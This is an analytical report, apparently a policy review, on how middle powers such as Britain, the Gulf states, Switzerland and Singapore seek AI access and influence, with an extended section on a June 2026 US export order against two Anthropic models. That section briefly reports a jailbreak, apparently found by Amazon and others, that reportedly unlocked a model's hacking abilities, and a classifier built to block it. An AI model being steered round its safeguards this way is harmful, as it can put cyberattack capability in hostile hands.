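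Rowan Wilkinson of Chatham House thinks the dispute may have sped up Anthropic's London expansion, and that the company may have meant the expansion partly as a signal to the Trump administration. But she also points to talent and to Britain's corporation tax, which she considers low for a company entering the European market, and says the move "could likely have happened in the next few years" anyway. Her account fits the evidence better than the claim that the dispute drove Anthropic abroad. The dispute may have affected when Anthropic expanded in London and by how much, but the company was going to expand there regardless.

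### A say in the rules, and insurance against a cut-off

A government with no frontier developer of its own has trouble writing rules for frontier models, because it depends on foreign companies to tell it what the models can do. Britain addresses this through the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models itself. In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software, while Anthropic still restricted it to a small group of organisations. The institute warned publicly that the model could "exploit systems with weak security posture". The Treasury, the financial regulator and the national cyber security agency discussed the danger with banks, and Anthropic promised British banks access within days so that they could test their own systems, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*.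 British officials could therefore judge the risk from the institute's tests, which few other governments could do.

The developer gets influence in return. In one letter to Amodei, Khan asked the company to bring more jobs and said he wanted to discuss "what AI safeguards you think are needed". A politician who wants a company's investment has a reason to look favorably on its advice about regulation.

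It is less clear that hosting more staff gives a government this kind of access. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the British government had already signed an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 on using AI in public services. At the same time, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and narrowed the institute's focus accordingly. Britain had thus moved towards the security-aligned approach a year before it presented itself as a refuge from that approach.

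The fear of losing access came true in June 2026, when the American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's top model. Swissinfo reports that the company had to take the model off the market without notice. The order applied to all foreigners, so British customers lost access even though Anthropic had 200 employees in London. Hosting a developer's staff does little to protect a country's access if it has neither a model of its own nor the computers to run one.

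Britain took a small step towards building its own model in March, when it announced a £40 million state-backed research lab after officials realised that the country had no competitor to the leading American companies. Anthropic spent $9 billion on infrastructure in the first half of 2026 alone, well over a hundred times as much. London has attracted researchers, but Britain has struggled to attract data centres. A week before OpenAI announced its new London office, it paused its main British data centre project, which The National attributes to high energy costs and uncertainty about copyright law.

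### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states offer computing capacity. Abu Dhabi plans a five-gigawatt AI campus costing more than $30 billion. It will house Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain aims to have more than six gigawatts of capacity by 2034, though its latest project with Nvidia is for 84 megawatts. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* sets out the commercial logic. In it, David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, argues that companies are regionalising their digital services to protect themselves from disruption, as they once did with their supply chains, and will look for stable jurisdictions. He calls the unpredictability of American policy a risk for the Gulf but also "a tremendous opportunity".

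Hosting a data centre protects a country's access to AI better than hosting an office, because it is harder for a foreign government to take away computers already in the country than a service that runs in Texas. Aleria, a company in Abu Dhabi, sells this protection to governments and businesses that want to run AI on their own infrastructure and keep control of their data. It also plans to install 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Switzerland, another neutral hub.

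But nearly all of this depends on American chips, and the American government has been tightening its export rules. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced new restrictions to stop companies from evading chip controls through data centres abroad. Trump then threatened to tax American companies that build them. The Emirates have responded by moving closer to the United States. They joined Pax Silica in January and were among nine American partners that pledged in November to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead thinks their competitive advantage would lie in data centres that prove "extremely safe", which in practice means safe enough to satisfy the American government. Eric Leandri, who runs Aleria, says the Gulf can become a respected partner within the global technology system without having to rebuild it alone. That strategy may be sensible,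 but it aims at reliable membership of the American supply chain and has little to do with neutrality.

### Switzerland's researchers

Switzerland competes mainly for talent. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland has twice as many AI researchers per capita as the United States, though Stanford HAI's figures put the ratio nearer 1.7. Per-capita figures make small countries look stronger, but for a company that wants to hire a few dozen excellent researchers in one city, a dense cluster matters more than a national total.

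Zurich is home to the technical university ETH and Google's largest engineering centre outside the United States. In the past two years, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded research there, Meta has also grown, and Jeff Bezos's AI venture Prometheus has opened an office. In 2025, the Robotics and AI Institute, an American research group, opened a European centre with ETH, and the German firm Neura Robotics moved development of a humanoid robot to the city. Each arrival makes the next one easier, because researchers who take a job in Zurich know that other employers are nearby if it doesn't work out.

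Unlike the EU, Switzerland has no general AI law. Marc Pollefeys, an ETH professor who also directs a Microsoft laboratory in Zurich, calls the Swiss approach "flexible and pragmatic". The authorities watch how other countries' rules work and check whether existing law in areas such as finance and health care already covers a problem before deciding whether to add rules. Companies like this because they can build first and deal with any new rules later. But it fits poorly with the promise of predictability, because a developer in Zurich knows that few AI rules apply today but can't know which ones the country will adopt later. The EU's rules are heavier, and the EU has already revised some of them, but they are uniform across a much larger market. Wilkinson counts this as an advantage over Britain, and the same comparison applies to Switzerland.

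It is hard to say how much neutrality contributes. Meldem says it has helped bring in foreign investment, but companies themselves tend to give more ordinary reasons. Neura, for example, cited the level of innovation already in Zurich. Pollefeys gives a more plausible account. He believes Switzerland's political and cultural neutrality helps it attract specialists from the EU, the United States and the Middle East, at a time when American immigration policy is turning many of them away. He also credits a strong local supply of graduates.

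Legal neutrality also costs Switzerland some business. Its restrictions on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses can apply to AI, and Pollefeys thinks they might limit access to large contracts with the United States, the EU or NATO. Some defence technology companies have already moved their headquarters out of the country. The rules will affect companies that sell the same software to hospitals and armies, though perhaps not chatbot developers.

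### Singapore and its wary clients

Singapore has the best claim to be a neutral hub in practice, because companies from both the United States and China go there. OpenAI, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and Google DeepMind have offices there, the legal AI company Harvey arrived in June 2026, and Anthropic plans to follow, according to three people cited in a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, which gives the state a financial interest in the company. Link-da, a local firm that sets up companies, says it has helped about 50 AI-related businesses from China since 2024.

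The two groups come for different reasons. American companies want engineers they can no longer easily bring to the United States, where the Trump administration has overhauled the main visa for skilled workers. Huang Lin, who founded Link-da, says Singapore sometimes approves an employment pass within three days, and the government has a special visa for AI talent. Vincent Tatan, an Indonesian engineer, moved there after his employer in the United States started the process of getting him permanent residency and then dropped it. He said he could have contested the decision but doubted it was worth the trouble and delay. Singapore also attracts companies with tax breaks for registering their intellectual property there.

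Chinese founders come to Singapore to reach customers who distrust Beijing. When two former executives of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, wanted to start an AI video business called Topview, Goh advised them to base it in Singapore. He expected international clients to worry about Chinese government oversight, and thought a Singaporean company would have a better chance of selling in the United States. His firm has invested more than $8 million in Topview since 2024. Topview does not offer its product in China. This is Singapore's export incentive in its simplest form, since the country earns from sales that its neutrality makes possible.

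Tan Yinglan, who runs the investment firm Insignia Ventures Partners, says basing a company in Singapore works for a Chinese founder only if they have given up their Chinese passport, employ no engineers in China, and keep the company's revenue, data and headquarters outside China. A founder who meets all these conditions has left China in nearly every respect, so it is unclear how much of the clients' trust comes from Singapore and how much from the founder's break with China. China has also shown that it will act against companies that leave.

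Singapore is not much of a meeting place either. Brad Gastwirth of the research firm Circular Technology describes it as a neutral hub for Chinese and American AI companies, but AsiaOne reports that people increasingly see it as a place to keep the two countries at a distance rather than as the bridge it once was. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, argues that both governments want to keep their technology separate. He worries that if Singapore does bring the two sides together, one or both governments may come to see it as a "grey space" through which technology leaks, and restrict it. If he is right, the country's neutrality is safest when the Chinese and American companies there have little to do with each other.

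### Whether "neutral" means more than "not Washington"

An obvious objection is that, apart from Singapore, these countries are not neutral. The foreign AI developers in London and Zurich are overwhelmingly American, and the Emirates belong to Pax Silica. Khan, whether out of courage or opportunism, took Anthropic's side against the American government. On this view, "neutral" is a euphemism for "not Washington", and the label will lose its appeal once an American administration stops quarrelling with American companies.

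Even the phrase "not Washington" overstates Anthropic's distance from Washington. London offered the company a second base, but it kept its headquarters in San Francisco, opened an office in Washington and went public on Nasdaq.

A defender of the hubs can answer that customers are buying predictability and don't care about legal neutrality. According to Bach, companies want their data in particular places because a regulator requires it or because they need to keep operating during a disruption. Neither reason involves the law of war. Legal neutrality can even get in the way, as the Swiss export rules do. So a country might belong to an alliance and still be a good place for an AI business, if its courts are reliable and its government doesn't change the rules suddenly.

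This is a good answer, but it holds the hubs to a harder standard than neutrality. A large data centre project in Britain lost momentum partly because OpenAI could not tell what the country's copyright law would be, and some British technology companies find the Online Safety Act, which governs online content, hard to work with. Gulf states can keep their own rules steady for decades and still have to wait for an export licence from the US Commerce Department.

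Predictability also depends on who owns the product. Topview has its headquarters and intellectual property in Singapore and does no business in China, so Singaporean law governs most of what its clients worry about. A London customer of Anthropic depends on a company headquartered and listed in the United States, and the June order took away the customer's best model though British law had not changed.

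## The case for common rules and middle-power coalitions

Most countries can't use either of the strategies described so far. They have no developer like Anthropic to tie to their armed forces, and few can offer a foreign developer engineers like Zurich's or money like Abu Dhabi's. Even a successful hub remains vulnerable, as Britain found when the June order cut off its customers along with everyone else's. Some writers conclude that these countries need common international institutions for AI. Others want middle powers to pool their money, computing capacity and market access so they can bargain with the United States and China, and some think individual states can gain influence as brokers between the two.

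### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of trade, climate and arms agreements to examine whether AI needs a single global body. They call the alternative fragmentation, a patchwork of organisations that work on the same problem but differ in scope, members and often rules. They compare the two on six criteria: political power; efficiency and participation; slowness and brittleness; the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules; forum shopping; and policy coordination.

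Political power and efficiency are two reasons to prefer a central body to a patchwork of separate forums. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy has no equivalent authority. For decades the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and nobody had the power to resolve the conflict with climate goals. A patchwork is also more expensive to take part in, especially for poorer states and civil society groups, because each forum holds its own meetings, requires its own reports and needs its own experts.

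But central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. A central body can also be brittle, since companies need to capture only one institution and a public failure can discredit later, better attempts. And it has trouble combining wide membership with strict rules. Negotiators stripped most legal obligations from the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left.

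Forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body suits it, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one organisation to another over the protests of developing countries, but campaigners won the ban on landmines by leaving a deadlocked forum. Separate agreements can also become coordinated on their own, as those on trade did when they merged into the WTO, but that took decades.

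Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body would be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because states would find it hard to replace. They recommend first watching whether existing organisations contradict one another, work together and fill gaps, and then deciding whether to create a central body.

Their case for tolerating fragmentation is weaker if AI divides into blocs. A patchwork can organise itself because the same governments sit in several forums and the organisations talk to each other, and exclusive membership would cut many of those links. They also warn that the real problem may be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would only complicate the power struggle. The WTO had American support, whereas the newest AI groups, Pax Silica and WAICO, each have one great power behind them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*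 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

### What divided data rules would cost

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the WTO and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies), estimates in detail what it costs to divide rules between blocs, though for data rather than AI. It uses a model of world trade that calculates how prices, production and exports adjust across countries and industries when a policy changes.

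Rules on moving data affect the model economy in two main ways. Strict rules make it more expensive to export, while safeguards make customers more willing to buy from abroad because they trust that their data is protected. (Requirements to store data at home add a smaller cost, which the economists modelled separately.) They estimated the trade costs from past trade flows and the value of trust partly from a questionnaire that 85 firms in 32 economies completed in 2022. Then they compared four scenarios:

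| Scenario | What governments do | Change in world GDP | Change in world exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | All remove their rules on data flows | −0.91% | −2.12% |
| Moving to the middle | All allow data to flow with safeguards | +1.77% | +3.60% |
| Geoeconomic fragmentation | Rival blocs require case-by-case approval for data sent to each other | −0.94% | −1.76% |
| Data flows doomsday | All require case-by-case approval for data sent anywhere | −4.53% | −8.45% |

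The study's summary puts the GDP loss from fragmentation at "more than 1%", slightly higher than the figure in the body. This loss is much smaller than in the doomsday scenario because countries keep their existing rules for data sent within their own bloc and many flows between the blocs already face restrictions.

The losses are also uneven. Upper-middle-income economies lose 1.2 per cent of GDP and high-income ones 0.9 per cent, but lower-middle-income economies gain 0.2 per cent because many belong to neither bloc and pick up some of the diverted trade. This gain from neutrality depends on the assumption that neither bloc imposes new barriers on outsiders, and it could disappear if the blocs made outsiders choose a side.

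Some of this applies to AI. A company that uses a foreign model through an API sends data abroad with every request, so a case-by-case approval rule would disrupt its work immediately. But the estimate leaves out the effects of losing access to chips or the best models, and it is based on the economy of 2017, before chatbots were a business. The OECD and WTO acknowledge that it also leaves out economies of scale. A frontier developer pays an enormous sum once to train a model and recovers it from customers worldwide, so splitting the market could cost more in AI than in most industries. Open-weight models would reduce the harm, since running one domestically sends no data abroad.

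A larger problem is that the model divides countries into an Eastern and a Western bloc and keeps existing rules in place within the Western one. A division between security-aligned and neutral countries would separate the United States from Britain and Switzerland, so the 0.94 per cent is not an estimate of the cost of that division.

The economists advise readers to pay more attention to how the effects arise than to the exact numbers. The comparison between fragmentation and moving to the middle supports common rules most, because the gain from shared safeguards is nearly twice the loss from splitting. But countries could adopt similar safeguards one by one, so the result supports compatible rules but provides little evidence on whether anyone needs a central institution.

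### Pooling money, computing and markets

Similar rules would not have restored anyone's access in June. To regain access, countries need something the United States wants, and few have enough of it on their own.

In late 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a policy institute, published *Trump's AI thaw*, a plan for Europe and the Gulf. It starts from the fact that both regions can lose access to technology for reasons outside their control. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, fearing that the chips would end up in China. The second Trump administration then let the two countries import hundreds of thousands of chips a year. The Gulf has capital and cheap energy, while Europe has a developed body of AI law and companies that need computing power.

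Under the plan, European companies that rent computing power in the Gulf would use "data embassies", which are data centres on Gulf soil that operate fully under European jurisdiction. The two regions would also treat the EU's AI Act as a basis for cooperation, and Europe would build more infrastructure of its own.

Two joint projects are already steps in this direction. The Emirati company G42 and the Italian firm iGenius are building Colosseum, a supercomputing centre in Italy that is to keep all its data in the country and give outside access only to Italian and European authorities. France and the Emirates have agreed to build a 1.4-gigawatt AI campus, larger than the planned Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi. ECFR describes Gulf capital as critical to both projects but gives no figures.

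Colosseum also shows the limits of the idea, because it will run on Nvidia chips. European law can govern the data inside, but Washington can still decide whether the centre gets new chips when the old ones wear out. A data embassy in the Gulf would have the same weakness, and European jurisdiction would not protect it from an Iranian missile attack. The partners also disagree about the rules. The AI Act bans real-time biometric surveillance for mass public monitoring, but Gulf governments consider such surveillance essential to public order. They also intend to keep working with China, and Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai shortly before the plan appeared. Since then the Emirates, one of the main proposed partners, have joined Pax Silica and so moved closer to the United States, a power the partnership was meant to guard against.

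Other proposals differ mainly in how much they expect a coalition to achieve. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets middle powers the modest goal of having enough capacity of their own to keep a real choice between suppliers. It accepts that they cannot match the United States or China in every layer of AI and should not try to become self-sufficient.

Forethought, a research group, wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms for frontier models that American companies get. It also wants them to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly, and to use that leverage to secure a promise that any superintelligent system will refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. Trade negotiators could demand equal terms now. The promise about superintelligence would be much harder to rely on, because middle powers would need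 to check how a foreign company had trained its model, and even American judges with jurisdiction over Anthropic have called its technology a black box.

### Brokers between Washington and Beijing

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the opacity of AI models creates an opportunity for middle powers. Nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a particular output, even with access to its parameters. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures, much as they approve medicines without knowing exactly how each one works, and this gives influence to whoever runs a trusted audit. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a technically capable country with ties to both could check those claims, or translate one side's rules into terms the other accepts. Tran calls such countries "technological swing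 states" and describes three ways they gain influence.

South Korea has delayed and hedged, putting off commitments that would be hard to reverse while keeping ties to both the United States and China. In 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China, yet it is an American ally and its chip plants depend on American equipment. When the United States tightened its export controls in 2022 and 2023, South Korea negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants without a licence for each shipment. The waivers gave the companies time to decide where to invest billions of dollars.

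Singapore practises selective alignment, working with different powers on different issues without joining either side overall. This is easier for Singapore than for South Korea because its strengths are data centres, undersea cables, cybersecurity and AI standards, and standards are easier to revise than chip factories are to move. Singapore introduced its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has updated it since. The framework draws on international practice, and industry groups use it as a template. Singapore's audit rules have influence beyond its borders because much of Southeast Asia's data passes through the country.

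India tries to change what governments think AI rules are for, a method called normative intermediation. It uses its position as both a leader among developing countries and a partner in American-led technology groups. When India chaired the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds that this language carried over into later negotiations.

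South Korea's influence comes from chips that others need, Singapore's from procedures they trust, and India's from its standing with many governments. South Korea gives the clearest evidence of bargaining power, because it obtained waivers from Washington. But the waivers depended on the American government's goodwill, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. India's success is harder to measure, because a summit can adopt new language without any developer changing a model.

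None of the cases shows the United States and China both accepting a middle power's certificate for a frontier model, which would be the best evidence that brokerage works. Tran presents the cases as a first exploration and does not claim that the three governments planned their strategies or that a central position leads directly to influence. The cases also leave out the EU, Canada, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

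Brokerage can also work against coalitions. South Korean firms lead in the memory that AI chips need, so a coalition bargaining over chips would badly want South Korea as a member. But if Tran is right, South Korea does best by committing to nobody, which would make it of little use to the coalition in a confrontation.

### Leicht's critique and the coalition side's answer

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI and middle powers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, thinks much of this effort has the wrong aim. He mainly criticizes the AI safety advocates who hope to use middle powers to change how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this strategy no longer works and does harm.

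It used to work, he says, because mid-level officials could write demanding rules for access to a large market, and foreign companies would adapt before their governments took much interest. Europe's data protection law succeeded this way. Now AI is a matter of national strategy, and a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the American government to intervene. He is equally sceptical of the campaign for "red lines" on AI at the United Nations, which he thinks has no power over a major state that objects.

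He gives the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI some credit for honestly describing in a paper what real pressure would take. By his account, the paper has middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure that the United States depends on. He thinks it would be impossible to win support for this plan because it offers no way to back down and every member would gain a great deal by defecting.

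Leicht considers the harm political because opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as a European import, while safety advocates in the middle powers appear willing to use their own country's scarce leverage for a global cause. He wants these advocates to work on problems their governments already have reason to care about, such as defending against criminals who use AI, or coping when work and revenue move from local employees to American developers that the country cannot easily tax. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

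But a country can't adopt a model it can't get, as Leicht is well aware. The archive of his newsletter, *Threading the Needle* (Leicht, 2026), lists a February essay on why middle powers should import frontier systems and a May essay, published a month before the June order, warning that access to them will soon be "scarce and selective". Bargaining over access passes his own test because it serves each country's national interest. His objection to outside pressure applies much more strongly to a coalition that wants American developers to train their models differently than to one that only wants to keep buying those models.

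Leicht has also considered a "moonshot", in which allied countries build a frontier model together. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and doubts their treasuries would pay. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, answers that middle powers should pool the leverage they already have. Both plans could fail if the United States splits off members one by one, but the leverage plan costs far less and doesn't depend on a technical project that might not work.

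Middle powers' leverage depends partly on whether developers value access to their markets. Schwab and colleagues set out two views. On one, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and add the extra paperwork only in Europe, so European rules barely affect the model. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and meeting them everywhere is cheaper than building a separate version. Schwab's team also think middle powers can build the practical arrangements that support international agreements even if they cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers, though only 22 per cent of the provisions the team found in these jurisdictions are in binding law.

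Supporters of a coalition have no good answer yet to the danger that countries will make separate deals. South Korea negotiated its own chip waivers, the Emirates entered an American-led group, and Britain courted Anthropic for itself. Each had sensible reasons, and a coalition would have to offer such countries more than Washington can offer them individually. Leicht thinks middle powers could one day become a "third center of gravity" in AI, but only if they first become stronger by pursuing their own interests.

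## Whether a host country can protect a developer from its home government

Sceptics think a neutral hub does not control most of what it offers, because its chips, cloud services and capital come mostly from the United States and the developer's parent company usually answers to American courts. The US government can cut off the chips, cloud services or capital. In November 2026, a remark by President Trump cast doubt on American plans for data centres in Australia. "We don't have sovereignty. We have a lease," said Prins Ralston, who runs the Australian Computer Society, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*.

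The sceptics' best evidence is the American export order of June 2026. It lasted 18 days and took two models away from customers in every country, including the United States.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, refused a wide range of requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

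At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either of its two top models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that this was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips.

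According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the flaw made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and that the administration imposed the order only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that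 Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying the technique consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it later tried the same tasks on other models. Amazon's report included one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled models over flaws this small, no developer could release a new one.

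Anthropic's account is specific enough for others to check, but it relies on the company's own tests. The government's account is harder to assess because the letter contained no evidence and Amazon would not discuss the details. There are some signs that the order was partly about Anthropic itself. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Pete Hegseth, who had blacklisted the company in March, publicly celebrated. According to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, led the talks in place of Dario Amodei, whose politics had annoyed the White House. But the government lifted the order soon after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which fits Sacks's account of what it wanted.

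Britain asked for an exemption from the order. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the government had spent the spring courting Anthropic. But a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for all countries than for allies alone.

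On 26 June Lutnick allowed a first list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A British engineer at one of these organisations could therefore use the model, but a bank in London could not.

On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, for users everywhere. Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters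 that Lutnick reserved the right, in a letter, to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### The legal tool and its weak points

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies sending semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

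Using one against a chatbot is more doubtful. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer has received an export.

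American rules treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But this applies only if the company releases the technology itself, and Fable 5's users never see its weights, the numbers set in training. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use.

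The government could respond that access amounts to release, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But according to Harvard Law Review, an engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the deemed-export rule still exempts the running version. Alternatively, the government could treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology, such as instructions for a cyberattack. That argument would justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for barring every foreigner from using the model at all.

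Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review calls the order's backing "novel and uncertain". No court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

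The US government's legal authority is in doubt over remote use of a model, but much less so over the transfer of its weights. If people in London use a model that runs in Texas, the US government's legal claim is weak, but it has great practical power because the developer can cut them off in minutes. If the developer copies the weights to a data centre in London, that is an ordinary export, and the US government can plainly require a licence for it. Once the copy is there, however, the US government can no longer stop the model by cutting a connection and has to pressure the people who run it. A host country that wants protection should therefore get the weights onto its own soil before any dispute begins.

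### A developer moves to London

Suppose an American developer registers a new parent company in London and moves its head office there. It keeps its laboratory in San Francisco and rents most of its computing power from American cloud companies. A year later, it has a dispute with the US government.

A developer that moved to Britain would still depend on chips under American control. Section 734.9(h) of the US export regulations covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology, which in practice includes the leading chips from TSMC in Taiwan. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026 kept the section's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Britain is not on the list of countries for which a licence is required, so for now the developer could keep buying chips. But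 the rule also lets BIS add countries to the list, and BIS immediately added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption in those five countries. A developer that moved its head office from San Francisco to Singapore would lose that advantage, which could make chips harder to get.

Sending an existing model's weights to London would be an export from the United States. The Biden administration had put some model weights on the control list, but the November rule removed that category. No listed control on weights as such now prevents a transfer to Britain, although the Commerce Department could impose a control overnight with an "is informed" letter. A model that the company trained from scratch in London would be harder for Washington to control, but it would probably still depend on code and methods from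 San Francisco, which Commerce could try to control too.

The American staff could mostly carry on. Section 744.6 of the regulations restricts what Americans anywhere in the world may do for certain foreign weapons programmes, military intelligence services and Chinese chip factories, but it does not stop them training a commercial model in London. The foreign researchers who stayed in San Francisco would be more exposed, because giving them access to controlled weights is a deemed export wherever the company has its head office. The deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. Rozenshtein notes that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

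The cloud contracts would be less safe in a serious crisis than under the export rules alone. BIS has long said that renting out computing power is a service, not an export. The November rule makes an exception for customers from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, but that exception would not affect a British company. However, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the United States has already restricted some cloud services to Russia. He would first have to declare a national emergency, and the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data from an American cloud provider, even if the data is in London.

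American shareholders do not by themselves bring a company under export controls, but they make it hard for the company to escape other American laws. Under section 7874 of the US tax code, if the old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new British parent, the United States generally taxes the parent as a domestic company unless it does substantial business in Britain. If the shares still trade on Nasdaq, American securities law also applies. If British investors took control as part of the move, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review the deal and the president could block it.

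A new address alone would therefore change very little. London could offer more protection against an order to work for the Pentagon, such as the one Hegseth threatened under the Defense Production Act, but only for staff and computers outside the United States. The San Francisco laboratory would still have to obey. To gain much independence, the developer would have to move its researchers, train its models abroad and find computing power that no American company owns, which is close to founding a new company.

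### China's hold on companies that leave

Chinese developers that move abroad face more personal pressure. Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), moved from China to Singapore and later agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities then barred its founders from leaving China. Singaporean law could protect the company's contracts and intellectual property, but it could not lift the exit ban. Beijing's instruction to another AI company, MiroMind, suggests that Manus was not an isolated case.

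A travel ban works whether or not a chatbot's answer counts as an export, as long as the founders, or people they care about, are in China. This explains Tan Yinglan's advice that Chinese founders cut their ties with China before moving to Singapore. An American developer in London has less to fear from its home government, since its executives can fly home and the company can sue the government, as Anthropic did.

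Beijing also reportedly plans to restrict foreign access to leading Chinese models. Such a rule would resemble the June order, except that Chinese developers have already published many of their models as open weights. Beijing could stop them from publishing new ones. Countries that had counted on Chinese models as a fallback would then keep the copies they have but slowly fall behind.

### Washington's measures on overseas data centres

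The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives the sceptics a stronger argument than the June order in one respect, because it governs the host country's own companies. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small by the standards of frontier AI.

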